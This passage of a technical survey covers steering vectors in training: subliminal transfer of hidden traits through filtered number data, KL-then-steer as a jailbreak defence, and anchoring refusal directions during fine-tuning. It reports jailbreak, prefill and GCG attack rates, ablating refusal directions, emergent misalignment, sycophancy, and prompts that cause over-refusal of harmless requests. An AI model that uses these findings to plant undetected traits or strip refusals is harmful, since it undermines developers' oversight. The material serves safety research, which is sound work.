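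The students learned every kind of vector, including the random ones. The cosine similarity between the change in the student's activations and the teacher's vector passed 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and the students predicted the steered teacher's numbers better than the original model did. Their behaviour changed visibly only when the vector could also steer the original model at run time. The vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang had produced those styles in fewer than 20 per cent of the teacher's own responses, and the students did not adopt either style. Testing only behaviour would therefore have missed several of the vectors that training had installed.

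Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, confirm the result for steered teachers but dispute it for prompted ones. They built each animal's vector by taking the model's activation on a prompt like "Tell me about cats" and subtracting the average over 55 animals. When they steered the teacher towards cats, the student's activations changed in nearly the same direction as the vector, most closely at the layer they had steered. The student of a prompted teacher preferred cats about as strongly or more so, but its activations showed no such match.

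This comparison is weaker evidence against the single-vector explanation than it may seem, because a vector from "Tell me about cats" need not resemble the effect of "You love cats". Their second test, which froze the model and trained only one added vector on the numbers, is stronger evidence. The added vector transferred the preference even better than LoRA when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but did not transfer it reliably when they came from a prompted teacher. The two groups mostly used different models, which may account for some of the disagreement.

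Students of prompted teachers also don't behave quite like a model with a fixed vector added on every input. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, with its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher. At LoRA rank 8, the student named cats 39 per cent of the time under the same system prompt, but only 3 per cent with an empty one and 1 per cent with one that called the model ChatGPT. A developer who checks for an inherited trait under a different system prompt could easily miss it.

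A vector that has no effect at run time may still have one after training. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the teacher vector steered Qwen and how strongly the preference transferred. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, steering had no effect and the preference did not transfer. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later reported strong transfer of preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate.

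### How numbers can carry a vector

Adding a vector to the activations changes the score of every token, including number tokens. Some of these changes reflect meaning, such as a link between cats and the number nine. Others are accidents of one model's particular weights. Blank and colleagues argue that filtering removes the meaningful changes but leaves the accidental ones. A student with the same weights can use the accidental changes to recover the vector.

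Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, which should create more accidental connections and weaken meaningful ones. With the noise, the preference shift was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried only one way of adding noise, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Accidental connections would also explain why transfer is strongest between copies of the same model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students and a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. A steered teacher is normally a frozen copy of its student, which is the case where transfer is strongest.

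A short calculation shows why ordinary SFT pushes a student towards the teacher's vector. Let p be the original model's next-token probabilities and q the steered teacher's. As before, J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation, so s = Jv lists how much each token's score changes per unit of steering. Averaged over the tokens the teacher might pick, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation is Jᵀ(p − q). Training moves in the opposite direction. For a small steering strength α, the dot product of that movement with v is

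v · Jᵀ(q − p) = Σᵢ sᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ≈ α Varₚ(s)

where Varₚ(s) is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability under p. A variance can't be negative. On average, then, every position at which steering changes the probabilities pushes the student towards v, whatever the text is about.

The push per token is weak compared with the sampling noise. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write 7 or 8, and steering raises the score of 7 by 0.2. The teacher then writes 7 about 55 per cent of the time. Each 7 in the training data contributes 0.1 to the dot product and each 8 contributes −0.1, so the average is only 0.01. Averaged over 100 such tokens, the push is about as large as the noise, and over 10,000 it is ten times as large.

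Blank and colleagues found this kind of signal in practice. They averaged gradients over 1,024 prompts and compared the cat-loving teacher's numbers with a neutral teacher's. The difference had a small but consistent component that pushed activations along v_teacher.

### Optimisers and LoRA

The training settings determine whether this weak signal accumulates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also scale down the updates to weights whose recent gradients have been large.

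In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the preference for cats transferred with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rates to reach similar final losses. They attribute this to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates and mask the signal. When they froze the tenth of the weights whose updates Adam scales down most and scaled the updates to the rest uniformly, the preference transferred. This suggests that Adam helps mainly by limiting the updates to these few weights.

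Nief and colleagues, however, found that SGD transferred preferences about as well as a version of Adam. Blank and colleagues tried their settings but could not reproduce the result. A plausible explanation from Feng and colleagues is that SGD needs a much higher learning rate and more varied data. In runs of 4,500 steps, SGD transferred the preference from 100,000 distinct examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated 30 times. The same version of Adam succeeded with the repeated examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer with SGD in the much smaller Pythia-160M, even when training updated all the weights. Adaptive optimisers therefore make transfer easier but are not necessary for it.

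Papers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. With prompted teachers, Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. But they had used one learning rate for all ranks, and when Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank they tested transferred the preference strongly.

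Penalising large weight changes had a similar effect to lowering the rank. With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 student did not acquire the preference without a penalty, but named cats about 80 per cent of the time with one. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple changes to the model, such as a preference for an animal. This fits the steering-vector explanation, since adding the same vector everywhere is a very simple change. These results also mean that developers can't rely on a low rank or a weight penalty to keep out unintended traits.

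They chose the learning rates that transferred the trait most, so their results show how strong transfer can be rather than how strong it usually is. When they instead chose learning rates by the loss on held-out numbers, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

Full fine-tuning gives less protection when the teacher is steered. In Blank and colleagues' experiments with steered teachers, it changed behaviour less than LoRA did, and cosine similarities with the teacher's vector were above 0.3, compared with above 0.5 for LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) uses a vector trained to make a chosen set of responses more likely. Feng and colleagues repeated this setup with 10,000 number lists per animal, running each setting only once. Transfer was about equally strong at all LoRA ranks from 1 to 256. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preferences, though less strongly for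 two of the three animals.

### Correlated features and filtering

These results suggest that a student trained to match a steered teacher can acquire correlated features along with the intended one. In the two-feature example, the steering vector combined honesty with caution. The calculation above shows that training pushes the student towards the whole vector, and the loss doesn't distinguish honesty from caution. But a feature that changes the token probabilities more will produce a stronger push, so the student could end up with a higher or lower ratio of caution to honesty than the vector has.

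This is an inference, because none of the experiments gave a teacher a vector with a known mixture of features and measured how much of each reached the student. The closest evidence comes from the random vectors, which show that a direction can transfer without a recognisable meaning.

A developer who suspects that an honesty vector also contains caution might delete cautious responses from the training text. The number experiments suggest this may not be enough, because the animal preference still transferred even though the filtered data contained no words about animals. Deleting cautious responses would likewise leave whatever effect the caution component has on the remaining tokens.

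Losses that compare full probability distributions, such as the one in ACSD, can transmit the feature in another way, because the teacher's probabilities cover words that never appear in the text. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with a teacher that they had fine-tuned, rather than steered, to favour bears. They excluded every student continuation that mentioned an animal, but the preference still transferred. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, they also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. This sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model. They acknowledge that some of the remaining tokens may still have been related to animals, but a developer who masks unwanted words would face the same difficulty.

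Changing the teacher may work better than filtering its outputs. Blank and colleagues prevented nearly all of the transfer by removing v_teacher from the prompted teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers. A developer who knew the direction for caution could similarly remove it from the steering vector before training. But as with refusal, one direction may not cover the whole feature.

Finding an unknown feature in the data is harder still. When Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on numbers generated by a steered teacher, its activations did not reveal the animal. Its gradients aligned with the correct animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. But the researchers already had a vector for each candidate animal, and they doubt they could have identified the right one without those vectors.

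## KL-then-steer: a divergence penalty that cancels side effects

The methods in the last two sections steer the teacher so that the student learns the vector's effect. KL-then-steer (KTS), introduced in *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), steers the student instead. The teacher is the original model without a vector, and the steered student learns to match the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. After training, developers still add a vector at run time when they want its effect.

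Stickland and colleagues wanted a way to adjust a model after release, for example when a new jailbreak appears, without retraining it. A developer can add a steering vector to one request and leave it off the next, but a vector strong enough to help tends to make the model worse at other tasks. When they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards harmlessness at the highest strength they used, its score fell from 6.53 to 4.67 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

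Side effects are still a problem for newer steering methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, though not KTS. Stronger effects generally came with larger side effects, and any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage.

### The training procedure

Let p_v be the student's next-token distribution with vector v added, and p₀ the original model's distribution without it. The loss is

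L_KTS = E_v[KL(p_v ‖ p₀)]

where E_v is the average over vectors from a training set. The student's distribution comes first, so this is a reverse KL. Stickland and colleagues trained rank-128 LoRA matrices on 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Each batch of 16 examples goes through these steps:

1. With a probability of 12.5 per cent, leave the student unsteered and go straight to step 5.
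2. Otherwise, pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger.
3. Draw five to ten pairs of sentences, one about the concept and one about something harmless such as tennis, and compute their mean-difference direction.
4. Multiply it by a random strength k between −c and c, and add the result to the student's activations.
5. Compute the KL divergence from the original model's predictions and update the LoRA matrices.

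The unsteered batches keep the student close to the original when nobody adds a vector. The unsteered student scored 6.63 on MT-Bench when training included these batches and 6.44 when it didn't. The final version used only concepts whose vectors had produced harmful answers in early tests. A wider range of concepts gave a score of 6.49, but differences this small could be chance.

The random sign rules out an easy way of cancelling the vector. Suppose the student can shift its own activations by a fixed amount b along v. As in the section on subliminal learning, let Varₚ(s) be the variance of the score changes per unit of steering. For small shifts, the loss is about

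½ (k + b)² Varₚ(s)

If k were the same in every batch, the student could bring the loss to zero by learning a fixed shift b = −k. It would then behave normally only with the vector added, and removing the vector would push its behaviour the opposite way. With k spread evenly between −c and c, the average of (k + b)² is c²/3 + b², so any nonzero b increases the loss. The student has to reduce Varₚ(s) instead, by making its later layers less sensitive to the vector.

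Training with a fixed vector can leave a model that works better without it. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, ran ordinary SFT while adding a vector at every answer token that pointed from the model's own answers towards the reference answers. The trained model solved more school mathematics problems without the vector than with it. Training had changed its activations in a direction nearly orthogonal to the vector, whereas SFT without the vector moved them partly along it. The vector had apparently supplied part of the change that the weights would otherwise have learned.

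### Results on jailbreaks

For the main test, Stickland and colleagues built a harmlessness vector from harmful requests paired with good and bad responses. These data were separate from the concept sentences used in training. They measured how often the model gave harmful answers to both plain requests and known jailbreak formats. They also tried a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The prefill test had only 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

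The table gives success rates in per cent. The paper reports strengths as negative multipliers, and the table shows their absolute values. "Preference training" is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks | Prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
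| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| Preference training | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| Preference training | 0.125 | 13.4 | 80 | 6.17 |
| KTS + preference training | 0 | 16.2 | 82 | 6.57 |
| KTS + preference training | 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points and the KTS model's by 0.20. At 0.75 the drops were 1.86 and 1.46, so most of the damage remained. Nonsensical text also counts as harmless under the jailbreak grader's instructions, so some of the apparent safety at high strengths may come from nonsensical answers.

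The paper's headline result is a 44 per cent reduction in successful jailbreaks with a 1.5 per cent drop on MT-Bench, but no model in its tables has both. The 1.5 per cent drop matches KTS alone at a strength of 0.5, which reduced successful jailbreaks by 13 per cent. In the paper's conclusion, the 44 per cent figure is for KTS combined with preference training, but in the table that combination reduced jailbreaks by about a third and lowered the MT-Bench score by 3.5 per cent.

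Preference training alone was a better defence than KTS alone. At the same MT-Bench score of 6.43, it allowed 14.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 17.7 per cent for KTS. It also took only about 50 minutes on 768 examples, while KTS took 12 hours. KTS helped when the researchers added steering to preference training, giving nearly the same jailbreak rate with a slightly higher MT-Bench score. But the lowest jailbreak rate, 7.7 per cent, came from steering a preference-trained model with rank-1 LoRA and no KTS, which scored 6.01 on MT-Bench. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning rather than a replacement.

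System prompts were a poor alternative here. A prompt describing the user's next instruction as suspicious cut jailbreaks to 11.6 per cent, but the model refused so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score fell to 3.54. With a prompt describing the user as suspicious, jailbreaks were at 15.2 per cent and the MT-Bench score was 4.44. These results are consistent with the good results for prompting in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where the prompts instructed the model to express a concept and gave it no reason to distrust the user.

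A developer can also avoid side effects by steering only the requests that a classifier flags as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so the original model kept its score of 6.53 without extra training. But steering also lost much of its benefit, because the classifier missed some harmful requests. At a steering strength of 0.5, the jailbreak rate was 20.0 per cent for the original model and 19.2 per cent for KTS.

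### Transfer to sycophancy

Stickland and colleagues then steered the same KTS model against sycophancy, without retraining it. The test used TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer. They built the vector from 40 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response chose the user's answer and the other chose the correct one. All columns except strength and MT-Bench are percentages.

| Model | Strength | Chose the user's answer | Correct, with suggestion | Correct, no suggestion | MT-Bench |
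|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71 | 28 | 35 | 6.53 |
| Original | 1 | 41 | 37 | 37 | 6.45 |
| Original | 1.5 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 6.13 |
| KTS | 0 | 68 | 28 | 38 | 6.63 |
| KTS | 1 | 35 | 41 | 44 | 6.61 |
| KTS | 1.5 | 22 | 39 | 38 | 6.24 |

The steered KTS model was less sycophantic and more accurate than the original at both strengths. A system prompt telling the original model to use its own judgement reduced sycophancy only to 56 per cent. But KTS did little to protect general ability in this case. At a strength of 1.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.40 points and the KTS model's by 0.39, so the KTS model scored higher only because it had started higher.

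The vector may also represent more than sycophancy. In every pair used to build it, the non-sycophantic answer was also the correct one, so the two features were perfectly correlated. At a strength of 1, steering raised the KTS model's accuracy from 38 to 44 per cent even on questions with no user suggestion to agree with. This suggests that part of the vector represents correctness, although the gain was only 2 points in the original model and disappeared in both models at the higher strength.

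### Why steering still works

Steering would have no effect on a student that minimised the KTS loss perfectly on every prompt. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that adding a vector while computing the fine-tuning loss produced gradients that opposed it, even when its direction was random. Yet steering at a strength of 0.75 still reduced successful prefill attacks by 16 percentage points in the KTS model, almost as much as the 18 points in the original model.

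Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. UltraChat contains ordinary requests, which look very different from jailbreaks, so the student learned to cancel the vector's effect on ordinary requests but not on jailbreaks. The use of different vectors in training does not seem to fully explain why the effect survived. The harmlessness vector did less damage to the KTS model on MT-Bench, so the training must have carried over to that vector at least partly.

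The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding jailbreak prompts to the training data. If it is correct, adding them should make steering less effective against jailbreaks. The sycophancy results fit the explanation less well, because TruthfulQA questions are harmless and steering still changed many of the answers. Multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer may be unusual enough to count as unfamiliar. Or the loss may mainly remove disturbances that affect many tokens, while a changed answer letter affects only one.

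On this account, the choice of training prompts separates the wanted effect from the side effects. A developer has to apply the loss to prompts where the vector should do nothing and leave out prompts where it should work. This approach is better suited to jailbreak resistance, which matters on unusual inputs, than to traits like honesty or a friendly tone. Developers want those traits in ordinary conversations, where the loss would train them away.

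Side effects can also persist on inputs that the training prompts don't cover. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with mean-difference vectors in English and four other languages. The intended effect was equally strong in English and the other languages, but relevance to the user's instruction, scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the others. Penalising the divergence only on English conversations might leave much of the loss in other languages in place.

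In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the divergence between a steered and an unsteered model peaked in the first few tokens of the response, where a model usually begins a refusal. A loss averaged over a long response gives those tokens little weight.

The KTS loss provides no evidence about what the vector represents. In the two-feature example, KTS would make the student less sensitive to both honesty and caution on ordinary prompts and leave both active elsewhere. A random vector could also reach a low loss, and a vector with no effect would have a loss of zero from the start. Stickland and colleagues did not steer with a matched random vector, so their results don't establish how much of the remaining effect depends on the vector's direction.

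### Later methods

More recent methods are also designed to produce normal behaviour on some prompts and steered behaviour on others, but most change the vector instead of the model. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi et al., 2026) optimises a vector so that activations at a later layer match the steered model's on one set of prompts and the unsteered model's on another. A corrigibility vector had raised Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent. A new vector, optimised to match the unsteered model on harmful prompts, brought compliance below 28.7 per cent and kept the intended effect.

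For a refusal vector, they swapped the two sets, matching the steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones. This restored the model's willingness to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics but lost most of the safety benefit. The original vector had cut harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, while the new one cut it only to 27.5. Aravindan and colleagues also point out that some effects can't be separated by prompt. If a vector makes the model speak another language, matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts makes it refuse in English again.

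Li and Kasneci, whose method learns which direction to remove from a vector, also apply the loss to only some tokens. On harmful prompts, they compare the steered and unsteered models only on words that typically occur in refusals, so the vector can still change the rest of the text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the steering itself to increase reward, with a penalty for diverging from the unsteered model.

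The closest method to KTS is supervised transcoder replacement, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *STR*. They replace one MLP with a wider, sparse network and train it together with a temporary steering vector. One loss term rewards the intended behaviour when the vector is on. A second penalises KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests with the vector on, and a third does so on several kinds of text with the vector off. Unlike KTS, this objective explicitly trains the model to keep the steering effect. After training, they discard the temporary vector and build new ones for the modified model.

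The next table shows their results with ordinary mean-difference vectors for corrigibility. Harmful compliance is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, using requests from three unseen datasets. The last two columns show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the corrigible answer, compared with the same model unsteered.

| Model | Harmful compliance, unsteered original | Steered original | Steered replacement | Gain, original | Gain, replacement |
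|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.4 | 45.9 | 14.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2 | 25.8 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.9 | 32.8 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

The replacement removed most or all of the increase in harmful compliance, but these vectors also had less effect on corrigibility in all three models. Yu and colleagues compare the steered replacement with the unsteered original, which makes the drop in effect look smaller because the replacement was already more corrigible before steering. The penalty may have trained away part of the wanted behaviour along with the side effect, but the higher starting point or fitting the vectors in a different network could also explain the weaker effect. With vectors optimised directly for corrigibility, steering the Llama replacement worked better than steering the original, so a penalty of this kind doesn't always weaken the intended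 effect.

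## Anchoring the refusal direction during fine-tuning

Developers can also use a direction to mark a part of the activations that fine-tuning should not change. The main example is refusal, which ordinary fine-tuning often weakens even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions, and tested them on plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The share of successful attacks rose from 6 to 61 per cent in Llama 2 7B, from 6 to 71 per cent in Llama 3 8B, and from 19 to 69 per cent in Qwen2 7B. They traced part of this increase to a change in the refusal direction and designed a loss to prevent that change.

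### Drift of the refusal direction

The refusal direction at each layer was the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last token and scaled to unit length. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing such a direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models, and that adding it induced refusals.

Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The similarity fell in all three models, most sharply in the first of ten epochs (passes through the data). The drift increased with layer depth in the Llama models but was largest in the middle layers in Qwen2.

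The original direction can still work after the cosine has fallen. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by (3, 0) before fine-tuning and by (3, 4) afterwards. The cosine between the two differences is only 0.6, but the prompts are still 3 units apart along the original direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) gives some evidence for this. In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on medical data, writing the base model's refusal direction into the weights of one layer reduced the success of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, by 87 per cent.

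### The projection constraint

The loss that Du and colleagues propose, called ProCon, keeps each activation's projection on the refusal direction close to its original value. With r for the original refusal direction at a layer, and h and h₀ as in the first section,

L_ProCon = Σ_layers Σₜ |r·h(t) − r·h₀(t)|

L = L_SFT + λ·L_ProCon

The inner sum runs over the answer tokens, and the loss is averaged over training examples. This loss differs from the projection penalty in the first section in that the target is the original model's projection instead of a fixed number, and the absolute value replaces the square. With the absolute value, the gradient with respect to the projection stays the same size as the deviation shrinks, instead of shrinking with it as it would under a squared penalty.

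The direction is computed at the last token of the prompt, but the loss applies only to the answer. If the training data are harmless, the loss never covers a harmful request. The loss also doesn't directly prevent the kind of rotation in the example above, since moving from (3, 0) to (3, 4) leaves every projection on the original direction unchanged. Du and colleagues still found that ProCon kept the recomputed direction closer to the original, especially in deeper layers. The constraint must therefore restrict the weights in a way that also affects positions and prompts the loss doesn't cover.

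Setting λ to 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training preserved accuracy on the reasoning task but gave only moderate protection. Setting it to 1 or 2 reduced harmful answers further but lowered task accuracy. Because drift was fastest at the start, Du and colleagues tried a warm-up phase with the strong constraint, followed by fine-tuning with no constraint. About four warm-up epochs were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed about 16.

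The constraint still helps after the developer has switched it off. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because the high loss at the start of training causes large weight updates, which do most of the damage to the model's safety, and updates are smaller once the loss has fallen. Longer training alone does not explain the benefit, because extending ordinary fine-tuning to the same number of epochs made the models less safe. Keeping a very light constraint after the warm-up gave no consistent improvement.

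They also added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. They reasoned that harmless instructions lie mostly on one side of the refusal direction, so constraining their projections does little to constrain those of harmful instructions. Adding the examples roughly halved the warm-up epochs needed, but the SFT term also trains the model directly on their safe answers.

### Results with one direction

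The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, with accuracy on 500 reasoning questions in brackets. SWAT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, shifts early learning onto weights that can change with little damage to safety.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 (41.6) | 5.7 (73.6) | 18.9 (63.4) |
| SFT | 61.2 (66.0) | 71.3 (76.6) | 69.1 (75.0) |
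| SWAT | 27.8 (66.8) | 31.4 (76.4) | 55.9 (75.4) |
| ProCon, light constraint throughout | 28.8 (66.2) | 62.7 (76.4) | 36.3 (74.8) |
| ProCon, warm-up | 20.5 (66.4) | 37.9 (77.0) | 33.5 (75.6) |
| SFT + safety data | 35.3 (66.8) | not tested | not tested |
| SWAT + safety data | 24.8 (67.2) | 11.0 (76.8) | 20.9 (76.2) |
| ProCon, light constraint + safety data | 17.0 (66.8) | 12.5 (76.8) | 21.2 (75.8) |
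| ProCon, warm-up + safety data | 12.9 (67.0) | 9.2 (76.2) | 17.6 (76.0) |

ProCon with warm-up and safety data had the lowest attack rate in every model and barely reduced task accuracy. Its attack rate was much lower than SWAT's with the same data in Llama 2, but only 1.9 points lower in Llama 3 and 3.3 points lower in Qwen2. With 540 test prompts, those two smaller differences could be due to chance.

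Only the Llama 2 results separate the effect of the constraint from that of the safety data. In Llama 2, each helped on its own, and combining them helped more. When Du and colleagues added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to the training data, attacks succeeded 15 per cent of the time with the combination, compared with 46 per cent with safety data alone and 67 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama 3, the light constraint did little by itself, so most of the improvement may have come from the safety data.

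Constraining every layer worked better than constraining only the last one. In Llama 2, the attack rate was 28.8 per cent with all layers constrained and 48.3 per cent with only the last layer constrained. The gap was smaller in the other two models.

The attack rates come from a keyword search that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a typical refusal phrase. Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 with warm-up, adding the safety data lowered the keyword rate from 20.5 to 12.9 per cent, but the average rating rose slightly, from 1.39 to 1.44. In that model, the extra data seem to have changed the wording of answers more than their harmfulness. Both measures improved in the other two models.

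### RefusalGuard: several directions

Because refusal may depend on more than one direction, *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) extracts several from the original model at each chosen layer. It describes them as a refusal cone, which contains every combination of the directions with non-negative weights. The training penalty, however, applies to the full subspace they span, so it penalizes movement both along and against each direction.

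The method freezes the original model and trains small modules that edit its activations as it runs:

h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are matrices with only a few rows, and b is a short vector. Rh reads a few coordinates from the activation, Wh + b computes new values for them, and Rᵀ writes the difference back. If the columns of B are the refusal directions, at right angles and of length one, the penalty at each layer is

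L_geom = average of ‖Bᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

Asif and Amiri sum this penalty over the edited layers and add it, with weight λ, to the SFT loss. It does not penalize changes the modules make outside the refusal subspace.

L_geom compares the activations just before and just after a module. It does not compare them with the original model's activations. An edit at layer 8 could stay outside the refusal subspace at that layer and still change the refusal component at layer 16, because the layers in between process the edited activation. ProCon would penalise the change at layer 16.

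As a stress test, Asif and Amiri trained five models on ten harmful examples each. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The RepBend method pushes apart activations for safe and unsafe behaviour.

| Method | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9 | 67.0 |

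The safest method was also the least accurate, and the same was true for the other models and tasks. The loss of accuracy was smaller when the training data was harmless. After training on school mathematics, the LoRA model complied with 36 per cent of AdvBench requests and had an accuracy of 81.0 per cent, while the RefusalGuard model complied with 3.5 per cent and had an accuracy of 79.3 per cent. Results for medical questions and general instructions were similar.

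Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the modules. Asif and Amiri separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B by varying the penalty weight λ. Without the penalty, the modules gave an attack rate of 41 per cent and a task score of 78.1. Setting λ to 0.1 lowered these to 12 per cent and 77.2, and setting it to 0.5 lowered them to 7 per cent and 74.9. The penalty clearly contributes much to the lower attack rate. The setup must differ from the main experiments, since the model's attack rate was already 7 per cent before any training. Of the five layers measured, layer 16 had the most damage to the refusal subspace, and the penalty reduced the damage at all five.

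Asif and Amiri report no results for different numbers of directions, so it isn't clear that several work better than one. Their safety metrics also conflict. On AdvBench, Gemma 2 9B with RefusalGuard refused 98.7 per cent of requests, yet 22.6 per cent of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. At least a fifth of its answers were therefore counted as both refusals and severely harmful. Either one of the metrics is unreliable, or the model often used refusal language but helped anyway.

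### Penalising all drift

A developer could avoid choosing a direction by penalising every change to the activations. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty, called LDIFS, which adds to the loss the squared distance ‖h − h₀‖² between the current activations h and the original model's activations h₀, at every fifth layer and every token. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions.

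| Training data | No penalty | LDIFS | KL penalty on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 26.8 | 2.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 24.4 | 2.0 |

LDIFS made almost no difference at any weight between 0.01 and 1. The weights may have been too small, which is a simpler explanation than that a drift penalty has to target a particular direction. LDIFS also barely changed the harmful skill, the share of incoherent answers or the learning of an unfamiliar arithmetic task. By the formula in the first section, the squared distance that LDIFS penalizes is the sum of a projection penalty and a penalty on every other direction, so a large enough weight would have to hold the refusal direction in place too.

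Anchoring the refusal direction may also prevent changes that fine-tuning is meant to make. The KL penalty in the table cut misalignment by at least 90 per cent, but it also prevented the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators, such as a plus sign that means multiplication. Accuracy on those tasks was at most 1 per cent, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

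*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) makes a general case for being selective, arguing that for a fixed total change in a model's behaviour, the result of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the directions of that change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) is selective about outputs instead, restricting the loss to a small set of safety-related tokens as SafeSteer does, but it keeps the model's confidence in those tokens at the level of a safe reference model.

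Better training data is again a strong alternative. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5 per cent of ordinary instruction data, selecting examples that misaligned models predicted poorly. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the model still learned the arithmetic task. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common defences, a model can behave well on ordinary questions and still misbehave when a question contains cues from the harmful training data.

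### What the constraint preserves

In a well-behaved model, the harmful prompts used to compute the refusal direction are typically prompts that the model classifies as harmful, is about to refuse, and that contain words like "bomb" and "hack", so the direction can contain all three features.

Adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so it must partly represent refusal itself. But fine-tuning seems to affect recognition of harm differently. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Asif and Amiri's Llama model refused only 25 to 31 per cent of harmful requests, yet a measure of whether its answers showed awareness of the harm stayed near 0.89 out of 1. If that measure is reliable, fine-tuning mainly broke the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Preserving recognition alone would then protect an ability the model was not losing.

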